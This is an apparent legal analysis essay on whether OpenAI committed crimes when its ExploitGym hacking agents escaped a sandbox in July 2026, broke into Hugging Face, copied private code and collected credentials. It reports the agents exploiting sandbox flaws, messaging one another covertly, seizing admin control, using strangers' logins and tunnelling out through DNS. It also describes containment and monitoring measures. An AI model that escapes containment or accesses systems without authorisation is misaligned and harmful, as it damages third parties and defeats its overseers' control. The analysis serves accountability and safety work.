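Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers, copied private code, and collected passwords and keys. OpenAI's staff had not asked them to do this and did not notice for about a week. On the public evidence, the company was probably careless but did not commit a federal crime. The main American computer-crime law applies to people who mean to get into someone else's computer, and OpenAI's staff meant to keep the agents inside a sandbox.

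That conclusion depends on what particular people at the company knew. Most of the public evidence comes from the technical report OpenAI released on 26 August. The report is detailed and often embarrassing to OpenAI, but it came out six days after Alabama subpoenaed the company's records, so the company had good reason to word it carefully.

### What OpenAI's staff saw

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it with some of its usual safeguards switched off to see the most its models could do. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells in a more restricted form, took part in the break-in, but a research model carried out most of it. OpenAI had trained that model to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents, and did not plan to release it.

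Agents got out of the sandbox and onto the internet in late May and again in July. In between, OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the tests.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Tests were still running a month later |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run | Advised that the run did not have to stop |
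| 5 July | An internal service had failed, and staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials |
| 5 to 7 July | They knew how the agents had done it | Fixed the known weaknesses, told the maker of the software, and restarted the tests |
| 11 to 13 July | They did not detect the break-in at Hugging Face | The tests continued |
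| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced the day before that it had been hacked | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 to 20 July | Another alarm led them to evidence against their own agents | Stopped ExploitGym and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | They had linked the two investigations | Told the public |

The signs in May came from training runs, not from ExploitGym. OpenAI's investigators later found that agents had also used other people's Hugging Face logins, exposed on the internet, that month. OpenAI has found no evidence that the main episode, on 26 May, was connected with the July break-in. Whether anyone noticed at the time would still matter, because using a stranger's login is the kind of access that computer-crime laws forbid.

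The staff on call in June had already worked out that the agents were using an internal service to pass messages and reach other parts of OpenAI's network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this and the other episodes as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

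By 13 July the agents had run their own commands on 41 of the Hugging Face workers that process datasets, and had downloaded four private collections of code. They had gone from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety*. The agents had also used accounts belonging to customers of two other companies.

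Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim, and learned only three days later that its own agents had carried out the hack.

### Was anyone reckless?

Recklessness always concerns a particular risk. Nobody is known to have died because of the July test, and a break-in at a company that hosts AI models did not obviously endanger anyone's life, so manslaughter and the ordinary endangerment offences do not apply. The relevant risk is that the agents would get into outsiders' computers and do damage there. A prosecutor would have to prove every element of the Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness for that risk.

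The risk was probably substantial when the tests restarted on 7 July. Agents had reached the internet in May and taken over an internal service in June. OpenAI had since fixed the weaknesses it knew about, which must have reduced the danger. But ExploitGym tests whether agents can find flaws, so fixing the known ones gave little reason to be confident that the agents would not find more.

The agents were back on the internet a day after the restart, through a previously unknown flaw. This was known only in hindsight, so OpenAI's training of its models is better evidence of whether it should have foreseen the risk. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the company found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. If staff knew this before July, they had less excuse for being surprised.

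Awareness is much harder to prove, because different people knew different things. The team that noticed the internet access in May knew the sandbox leaked, but may have had no say in the July test. The staff on call in June knew agents were misusing OpenAI's network and advised against stopping them. That looks bad, but they may have thought that only OpenAI's own machines were in danger. A company is generally free to put its own computers at risk, and someone who recognises only that risk is not reckless about other people's computers.

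The most important decision was the restart. By then OpenAI's responders had found that agents had administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know that the agents had built a message board, or understand why it mattered that they were communicating. But anyone who knew that hacking agents had seized an internal service could see that the agents were dangerous without knowing about their messages.

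What the leaders knew about May matters more. If they had heard that agents could reach the internet, and learned in July that agents could take over a system, a jury could infer that they saw the danger of agents doing both. If nobody had told them about May, they could honestly have believed that the agents would stay inside the company once the service was repaired. If that belief was unreasonable, they would be negligent but not reckless.

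(Even if a federal court combined the May team's knowledge with the July responders', that would not easily prove that OpenAI consciously took the risk.)

OpenAI had a respectable reason for running the test. A developer that doesn't know how well its model can hack cannot design suitable safeguards for it, and testing with the safeguards on would understate the danger. That justifies testing, but it only weakly justifies restarting after two days. A delay would have slowed OpenAI's research somewhat, but no customer was waiting for the model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI did not plan to release it.

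The company could also have restarted with the network closed. OpenAI says it had left some connections open because certain tasks needed software packages or web pages, and it had tried to balance security against usefulness. But on 20 July it cut off all outbound access from these test environments at once. This presumably stopped the tasks that needed a connection, which was a real loss but not a large one compared with the danger to other people's systems.

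It is harder to say whether the restart was a gross deviation. OpenAI had isolated the agents, though imperfectly, and its monitoring tools raised alarms. On 5 July it took the compromised service offline within hours, and on 6 July it warned the manufacturer. These steps suggest that OpenAI was trying to contain its agents. OceanGate, by contrast, had evidence of damage to its submersible's hull and kept diving without repairing it.

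On the other side, OpenAI let a run continue after its staff had traced suspicious activity to it, then failed to notice a break-in that lasted more than two days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company also broke its own internal policies. If California can prove that, a jury could compare the restart with a standard OpenAI had set for itself.

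Other developers' practices would probably help the defence. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. That makes it harder to persuade a jury that OpenAI was far less careful than other developers, though it doesn't settle whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

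On this evidence, a civil negligence claim looks strong. A jury could perhaps find the restart grossly negligent, but a finding of recklessness would require proof that someone with authority over the test had made the connection between the internet access in May and the takeover discovered in July.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Even proof of recklessness might not be enough, because recklessness is not a crime in itself. A prosecutor would also have to show that the test broke a specific criminal law. The obvious candidate is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which contains three offences of damaging a computer in section 1030(a)(5).

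| Provision | What the defendant must do | State of mind about the damage |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly send a program, code or command | Intends it |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | Reckless |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | None required, but the access must cause both damage and financial loss |

The wording of the middle offence seems to fit experiments that go wrong. The offence carries up to five years in prison for a first offender if the losses reach $5,000 in a year or the damage affects ten or more computers. Hugging Face must have spent far more than $5,000 investigating and repairing its systems.

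A prosecutor would have little trouble proving most of the other elements. The Act protects practically every computer connected to the internet, and Hugging Face had not given the agents permission. The "damage" element could be disputed, because the Act defines damage as impairing data or systems, and merely copying a file may not do that. But the agents also altered a private code repository and set up their own processes on Hugging Face's machines.

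The test is hard to call a crime because the law requires someone to have "intentionally" accessed a computer without permission. Recklessness is enough only for the damage. The agents persistently sought such access, but they are not people who can commit a crime, and OpenAI's staff wanted them to attack only the practice targets.

A prosecutor could try to get around this by calling the agents a tool. A person can commit a crime through a tool or an innocent helper. For example, a man who tells a child to take a wallet from a coat is guilty of theft. Federal law covers such cases, but only when a person "willfully causes" another to do the forbidden act. A developer that wrongly believes its agents are locked in has not willfully caused them to break into anything.

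The prosecutor could instead argue, following Diamantis's proposal, that the agents' aims count as the company's own, as an employee's would. A court would have to invent that rule in a criminal case, and judges are rightly unwilling to make conduct criminal after it has happened.

The argument that the test was a crime would be stronger if an engineer had noticed agents using strangers' logins during a run and had let them carry on because the results were interesting. The engineer would then have known about the unauthorised access and chosen to continue it. It would still be arguable whether failing to stop an agent is the same as accessing a computer, but a jury might well think so if the engineer was running the experiment. OpenAI's account describes no such decision, only people who saw dangerous behaviour and underestimated it.

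California's hacking law, Section 502 of the Penal Code, also requires that a person act knowingly. It covers anyone who "causes to be accessed" a computer without permission, which plainly includes someone who uses software to do it.

### The student who released a worm

The closest precedent dates from 2 November 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program, or worm, onto the early internet. He wanted to show how weak computer security was. He designed the worm to spread widely without attracting attention, and built in a limit on how often it would copy itself to a machine that already had it.

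Morris set the limit badly, and the worm copied itself far more often than he expected. Machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed down or crashed. When Morris saw this, he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

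Morris argued that he had never intended to harm anything. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeal court held that, under the version of the Act then in force, the prosecution did not have to prove that he intended harm, only that he intended to access computers without authorisation. Morris received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

Like Robert Morris, OpenAI was investigating security, did not want to cause damage, and misjudged what a program would do once it was running. A prosecutor could fairly argue that *Morris* rules out the defence that an experiment got out of control.

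But Morris released his worm on purpose so that it would enter other people's computers, and only the amount of trouble it caused there was accidental. What OpenAI did is much closer to a case in which Morris had kept the worm on a few disconnected machines in a laboratory and a careless colleague had plugged one of them into the network. The appeal court's reasoning would have favoured Morris in that case, because he would not have intended any access.

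A student with a fairly simple program became a felon, while a large company whose agents spent days inside another firm's systems may have committed no federal crime. Still, the law had a sensible reason to focus on intention. In 1988, a program that broke into a computer did so because somebody had written it to, so asking what the author intended identified nearly everyone who deserved punishment. That question is much less useful now that agents choose their own methods.

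### The case for a prosecution and the case against

The argument for prosecuting OpenAI starts with the warnings it had. It had built models that were good at hacking, removed some of their safeguards, and learned on at least three occasions that the models were misbehaving. California called the attack "entirely foreseeable" in its complaint. If a security firm had done the same with an employee who had a similar record, few people would accept that the firm had no responsibility for the break-in.

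That is a strong argument for liability, but it doesn't establish intent, which the statute requires. Foreseeing that an agent may break into a computer is different from intending it to. To treat the two as equal, a court would have to ignore the intent requirement.

On the other side, the legal news site Above the Law has compared the test to a car crash test. Carmakers deliberately wreck cars so customers don't die in them, and it would be perverse to punish them for the wreckage. Similarly, a developer has to let a model attack something to learn how dangerous it is.

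The comparison with crash tests fits the test itself and the damage inside OpenAI, but it doesn't fit what happened to Hugging Face well. A crash test takes place on a closed site and destroys only the carmaker's property. If a test car broke through the fence and hit a neighbour's house, people would ask why the fence hadn't stopped it, and nobody would excuse the carmaker on the ground that crash tests save lives. The value of crash tests would hardly matter if another car had got through the fence six weeks earlier and the company had patched the hole and resumed testing after two days.

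OpenAI's better defence is that it did not hide what had happened. People have been prosecuted for concealing a failure when they were not prosecuted for the failure itself. In 2016 hackers stole the data of 57 million Uber passengers and drivers. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, paid them $100,000 and hid the theft from a federal regulator that was already investigating the company's security. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the regulator and concealing a crime, although he had no part in the hack.

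OpenAI, by contrast, told Hugging Face the day it made the connection and told the public the next day. A charge like Sullivan's therefore looks unlikely on the known facts. That assessment doesn't cover what the company later told investigators, which California is dissatisfied with.

### The gap in British and Australian law

A British prosecutor would face much the same obstacle. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, gaining unauthorised access to a computer is an offence only if the person intends to get access and knows that it is unauthorised. Section 3 covers acts that impair a computer. Causing such an act counts as doing it, so using an AI agent is no excuse. Recklessness about the impairment is enough, but the defendant must still know that the act is unauthorised.

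Parliament added a more serious offence, section 3ZA, in 2015. It covers unauthorised acts that create a significant risk of serious damage to human welfare, the economy, the environment or national security, even if the damage never happens. This makes it close to an endangerment offence for computers. Recklessness about the damage is enough, but the defendant must again know that the act is unauthorised. The maximum sentence in the worst cases is life imprisonment.

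These offences do not cover a developer that carelessly lets an agent escape. The developer is authorised to start a test on its own machines, and it does not know about the agent's unauthorised break-in. A prosecutor could point out that everyone at the company knew Hugging Face had given no permission, but that matters only if they also knew the agents were in its systems.

Gross negligence manslaughter does not depend on unauthorised access. If a British developer's agent switched off a hospital's monitors and a patient died as a result, the developer could be convicted without having intended to enter the hospital's network. If the agent only copied the hospital's records, the developer would probably face a civil claim and a data-protection fine instead.

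Australian law is similar. Under the federal Criminal Code, causing unauthorised access to restricted data is an offence only if the person intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised. For the offence of impairing data by modifying it, recklessness about the impairment is enough, but the person must still know that the modification is unauthorised.

These rules may soon matter, because Australia is looking into access to a portal of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. California alleges that OpenAI's agents have attacked foreign government databases of sensitive health information, which would fit the Medicare incident. Access to medical records is more serious for the people concerned than the theft of a company's code, but it doesn't make it easier to prove that a developer knew what its agent was doing. If the agent had been able to change or delete records that doctors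 rely on, the danger to patients would be a separate and much stronger ground for a criminal case.

### One incident or many

California also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The legal weight of that number depends on what the agents did, since a loss of control could mean anything from briefly reaching a forbidden website to stealing a stranger's password. A prosecutor would want to know how many of these incidents involved outsiders' computers and how many happened before 7 July, because only earlier incidents could have warned OpenAI about the restart.

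The dates matter in the same way for the other attacks that have become known since the summer. If OpenAI learned in September that an agent had entered a database in June, that is little evidence of what its staff knew in July. An escape after 20 July would be harder to defend, even if it did less harm, because by then the company had traced a real break-in to its own test.

Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own, which suggests that containing agents is difficult even for well-funded companies. This counts against a finding that OpenAI fell far below the usual standard. But a developer that reads about a rival's escape and leaves the same kind of vulnerability unfixed has been warned almost as clearly as if its own agent had escaped.

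A fair comparison of such incidents must consider both the damage the agents did and what the staff knew. A break-in that would be an accident if the staff had no sign of trouble could be a crime if they were watching it happen. Companies that look harder for escapes also find more of them, so a long list of disclosures may reflect good monitoring as well as bad containment.

### The inquiries

State officials have mostly used civil law. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked the company to stop tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show it could run them responsibly. They also told OpenAI to preserve its records and not to punish whistleblowers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the letter as a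 demand for transparency and accountability.

Alabama went further on 20 August with a civil subpoena under the state's law on deceptive trade practices. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) contains 16 requests, including one for the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of any model test. When he announced the subpoena, Attorney General Steve Marshall called the incident an "AI lab leak" and said his office would examine whether OpenAI had broken consumer-protection laws (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). OpenAI had until 14 September to answer.

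Consumer-protection law fits this case poorly because it deals mainly with businesses that mislead or mistreat their customers, whereas Hugging Face was the victim of a break-in. As The Next Web notes, none of the 16 requests mentions consumers in Alabama. Marshall's best option is probably to show that OpenAI told its customers its testing was safer than it was.

California has gone the furthest. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. On 16 November, he announced a civil lawsuit against the company under public nuisance law and California's unfair competition law, the second of which lets the state argue that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. Bonta wants an injunction, civil penalties and an order requiring OpenAI to remove the danger.

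Public nuisance traditionally covers interference with a right that everyone shares, such as blocking a road or polluting water. Bonta argues that badly contained AI agents threaten everyone who uses a computer connected to the internet. A court may find that too broad, but unlike the hacking statutes, this theory does not require California to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in. Public nuisance is also a misdemeanour in California, but Bonta chose to bring a civil case, which has a lower standard of proof and lets a court order changes to how OpenAI runs its tests.

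California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The state alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Companies often dispute how much they must hand over, and openly withholding documents is very different from falsifying them. Cruise faced a criminal case because it falsified a crash report.

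The purpose of Delaware's inquiry is less clear. The state's Department of Justice has served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a year after approving the company's restructuring as a for-profit business, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). The department prosecutes crimes and also oversees nonprofit organisations, including the OpenAI Foundation, a defendant in California's suit. The subpoena could serve either role. The Australian inquiry could likewise lead to regulatory action over privacy or to a criminal case, depending on what investigators find the developer knew.

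Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the FBI before anyone knew who was behind it. The FBI investigates crimes under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but a victim's report does not mean prosecutors will treat OpenAI as a suspect. Members of a Senate subcommittee have written to Altman with questions, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Congress can demand answers and change the law, but it cannot charge anyone with a crime.

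The civil cases could still produce evidence for a criminal one. Alabama has asked for the names of everyone involved in the test, all documents about earlier intrusions, and employees' safety complaints. If those records showed that a manager had read about the May internet access before approving the July restart, they would support a finding of recklessness. To prove a crime under the federal statute, investigators would need rarer evidence, such as a message showing that someone watched the agents working inside another company's systems and decided to let them finish.

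## Which precautions keep an AI test lawful?

No statute tells a developer how to test a hacking agent safely, so a court would have to work out for itself what a careful developer does. It could borrow from fields that already experiment on people or near them, such as drug trials, virus research and the road-testing of self-driving cars. Read together with the law of negligence and recklessness, their rules suggest eight precautions:

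- isolation that matches what the system can do
- exposure that grows in stages
- competent supervision
- a stopping rule chosen in advance
- a real response to warnings
- independent review
- a record of who accepted which risk
- prompt notice to anyone affected

A developer that skips one of these precautions is not automatically negligent. It can test a chatbot that plans holidays without a review board, for example, but each omission becomes harder to justify as the system becomes more dangerous.

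### Isolation and stages

A stronger sandbox often costs little compared with the harm it could prevent, and a developer that goes without one in that case takes an unjustifiable risk. The strength needed depends on the system. American microbiologists use four biosafety levels, and the laboratory chooses one before work begins, based on how dangerous the microbe is and what the staff plan to do with it. At level 1, students can grow harmless bacteria on an open bench. At level 4, scientists who study Ebola typically wear airtight suits with their own air supply, inside a sealed zone.

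An AI developer often cannot say how dangerous its agent is before testing it, because the test is meant to find that out. Microbiologists have the same problem with unknown samples, and generally use stricter containment until they know more. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a policy from May 2026, similarly treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI says it has assumed that a model crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule that out. Unlike a virus, an agent that hunts for security flaws may search for a way out, so the safest sandbox for it has no outside connection at all.

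Testing in stages lets a developer learn from small failures before risking a large one. In the London trial of the drug TGN1412, staff started six men's infusions about ten minutes apart, so all six had received the drug before staff could learn from the first man's reaction. European regulators now advise giving a risky new drug to one volunteer and waiting before treating the next. California similarly issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a driver, testing them without one, and offering them to the public.

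A developer could test its agent first on disconnected machines, then on a simulated internet, and connect it to the real internet only if the earlier stages went well. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Small runs provide weaker evidence about a model that is about to become much more capable, so the developer has to keep checking during training.

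### Supervision, stopping rules and warnings

Uber put a safety driver in its car in Tempe but rarely checked whether she was watching the road. California requires companies to train their test drivers, who must monitor the car and be ready to take over. The people who oversee some AI tests in the European Union must have "the necessary capacity, training and authority", according to activeMind.legal's *Article 60*. Authority is the easiest of these to overlook. An on-call engineer who sees an alarm at night but needs a vice-president's permission to stop the run cannot really supervise it.

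A stopping rule helps keep staff from continuing a harmful test because they believe in it. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting the drugs to prevent sudden deaths. A large American trial tested this, and a committee of outside experts reviewed the deaths during the trial, using statistical limits for stopping. By 1989, 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on a placebo, and the researchers stopped giving those drugs. Doctors who believed in the treatment could easily have explained away the early deaths.

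A developer doesn't need statistics to set a rule for stopping a test, because one escape is enough reason to stop. It could decide to end the run if the AI contacts any outside computer. If a manager overrides that rule, a prosecutor can show that the company had considered such contact dangerous, which helps to prove both awareness of the risk and a gross deviation from reasonable conduct.

Many warnings will be false alarms, which will tempt staff to ignore the next one. Suppose that one run in 250 is an escape, and that a monitoring tool sounds an alarm in half of the escapes and in 1% of the harmless runs. In 25,000 runs there will be 100 escapes, which set off 50 alarms, and 24,900 harmless runs, which set off 249. Only about one alarm in six is real, but a one-in-six chance of a $500 million loss is an expected loss of more than $80 million, which would justify a very expensive pause.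 The developer should also limit the disruption from pausing a single run, or its staff will tire of the false alarms.

### Review, records and notice

The law compares a defendant with a reasonable person, whose judgment isn't swayed by a deadline. Before a test, a developer can come closest to that person's opinion by asking an independent reviewer. Under the Common Rule, the board that reviews research on human subjects must include at least one member with no other ties to the institution, and members with a conflicting interest may not vote. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is less independent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes it as a group of the company's own leaders. Management can reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Outside advice also helps a developer's defence, as it helped the Fukushima executives, provided that the developer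 told its advisers the truth.

A record of who accepted a risk serves part of the purpose of an engineer's seal by identifying who is responsible. In American drug trials, the lead doctor at each site signs a form promising to run or personally supervise the research there. A useful record for an AI test would identify the person who approved it, the specific dangers she accepted and the evidence she relied on. OpenAI's governance framework commits the company to writing down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that judgment. Such a record makes a prosecution easier, but without one a jury may conclude that nobody considered the danger.

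One reason for prompt notice is the duty to deal with a danger one has created, even by accident. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter in an English house fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find the mattress smouldering, and went back to sleep in another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had started the fire and did nothing about it once he noticed. A developer that learns its agent is inside a hospital's network can phone the hospital even if it can't remove the agent. American drug companies have seven days to tell the regulator about an unexpected and life-threatening reaction that their drug may have caused, but that would be far too long for an agent that moves between machines in minutes.

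### What AI rules require in December 2026

According to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, the EU's AI Act exempts most research and testing done before a system reaches the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, for which Articles 57 and 60 set rules.

Article 57 of the EU AI Act covers "regulatory sandboxes", programmes in which a developer tests a system under a regulator's supervision. The test need not run in a closed computing environment. The developer and the regulator agree on a plan, and the regulator can suspend the test. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, a developer that follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines under the Act, but it remains liable for damage to outsiders.

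Article 60 covers real-world tests outside these programmes. The developer must submit a plan, and no answer from the regulator within 30 days normally counts as approval. A test can last six months, with a possible extension of another six by the developer. Participants must generally give informed consent, and the system's decisions must be possible to reverse or disregard. The developer must report any serious incident and immediately reduce the danger or, failing that, stop the test.

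Article 60 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. In July 2026 an amending law, the AI Omnibus, extended it to more products, such as medical devices, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* shows. A new *Article 60a* lets member states allow similar tests for another group of products, including cars and aircraft. The Omnibus also delayed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the delay covers only one chapter of the Act, which does not include Article 60. A timeline by the data policy think tank FPF (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date did not change.

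California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models before release, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the incident rule covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running in July. BillTrack50 puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million.

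New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). According to IRMI, developers reporting under the New York law must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, and the attorney general can enforce the Act but private citizens cannot sue under it. Amendments in March 2026 brought the Act closer to California's law and gave New York's financial regulator the power to make detailed rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

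The federal government relies on voluntary commitments from AI companies, which are due from December 2026. The Trump administration prefers one comprehensive federal law to differing state rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| Rule | Date | Main duty | Effect on an internal test like OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 57 | Every member state needs a regulatory sandbox by 2 August 2027 | Follow a plan agreed with the regulator | None, unless the developer joins a programme |
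| EU AI Act, Article 60 | Since 2 August 2026 | Obtain approval and consent for real-world tests of high-risk systems | Probably none, because the developer meant to keep the agents inside |
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | The framework may apply; no duty to report the break-in |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, with reports within 72 hours | Not yet in force |

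None of these rules requires a developer to get permission before running a hacking agent on its own machines. They may also do little for a victim who sues. Choi notes that breaking a safety statute can by itself prove negligence, but reporting a break-in late doesn't cause the break-in.

### OpenAI's new safeguards

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The details here come mainly from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

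OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a barrier cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out. The company monitors all output from its frontier models and automatically stops the work if it detects that one has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself goes down.

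Those 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to decide. On 20 September an agent in training used a misconfigured DNS service, which looks up internet addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. The pause was a much better response to a warning than the two-day restart in July, though a court would want to know why stopping one agent took so long.

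The precautions for internal use are harder to assess. Once staff begin using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk and relies more on alignment, which means training the model to behave as its developers intend. But it also says that alignment alone is not yet reliable enough to prevent harm during research. After an accident, a court would therefore look closely at the tests OpenAI relied on when it decided to let the model out of the sandbox.

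OpenAI's review remains largely internal until a model is close to public release, when outsiders test the most capable models. Any employee can propose that OpenAI publish an incident, and its Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. OpenAI promises to investigate every failure of its safeguards but to disclose one only where that is possible and appropriate, which leaves it a good deal of discretion.

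American claimants generally can't use improvements like these to prove that the July test was negligent. The federal rules of evidence exclude later improvements for that purpose, partly to avoid discouraging them. A claimant may still cite the improvements if OpenAI denies that a precaution was feasible. A court can also compare any later test with these improvements.

### Promises as evidence

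A safety policy that names a danger helps to prove that the company could foresee it. If the policy prescribes a precaution, the company will struggle to argue that the precaution was impractical. American courts usually let a jury hear that a company broke its own rules, but they do not treat this as negligence in itself, because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does. In a criminal case, a signed exception to the policy would be more damaging than the policy itself, because it shows that a particular person considered the risk and took it.

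SB 53 goes further by penalising a large developer that does not follow its own published framework. OpenAI says its governance framework serves this purpose under the law, but the framework's risk procedures apply to released models and only in some cases to models used internally. California could therefore apply the law fairly easily to GPT-5.6 Sol, and with more difficulty to the unreleased research model that did most of the hacking.

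OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves a similar gap. It requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the highest danger level, "Critical", whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. For a model one level below, the comparable promise applies to deployment, so a dangerous test of that model might not break any promise.

The more weight courts give to these policies, the more reason developers have to make them vague. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels. In August 2026 OpenAI said its safety rules were outdated and that it was rewriting them (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). A developer can have good reasons to revise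 a policy, but if it drops a promise a week before a test that would have broken it, a prosecutor will certainly show the jury both versions.

### Custom and compliance

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held a tug owner liable for losses in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, even though most tug owners did not supply them. Two of its tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs had heard the storm warnings by radio and taken shelter. Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

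Radios were already cheap and fairly reliable by 1928, which limits how far the case extends. Choi points out that a reasonable AI developer would not have to use research that is not yet well established in practice. A court would expect the developer to close a connection that the test does not need, but not to prove mathematically that the sandbox is secure.

Following industry custom is a better defence to a criminal charge than to a civil negligence claim. A jury will hesitate to call conduct a gross deviation if every rival does the same, unless the industry already knows that its usual practice is inadequate. After the July break-in, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* said that the company's investigations showed why the whole industry needs stronger safety and cybersecurity standards. A competitor that knew this and kept running its agents in poorly secured sandboxes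 would struggle to claim that it thought they were adequate.

Complying with regulations also helps the defence but does not settle the matter. When Lilly Gray's Pinto burned, the federal standard for fuel tanks did not yet include a rear-impact test, so the car's compliance showed little about the defect that killed her. A regulator's approval of the specific AI test would be much stronger evidence of reasonable care if the developer had disclosed what it knew. Even then, the protection in Article 57 covers administrative fines and does not mention manslaughter.

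### When paperwork replaces care

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and feedback). The company hopes the documentation will eventually amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use.

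Safety cases can fail badly. A British military aircraft, a Nimrod, had a recent safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had treated the work as paperwork, missed key dangers and left many hazards unresolved.

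A court should ask whether the paperwork ever led anyone to change or delay a test. If a review committee has approved 200 tests without delaying or altering any of them, its approval of the next one is weak evidence of care. A signed document that records an unresolved hazard can be worse for the defence than no document, because it proves that somebody knew about the hazard.

### Two tests compared

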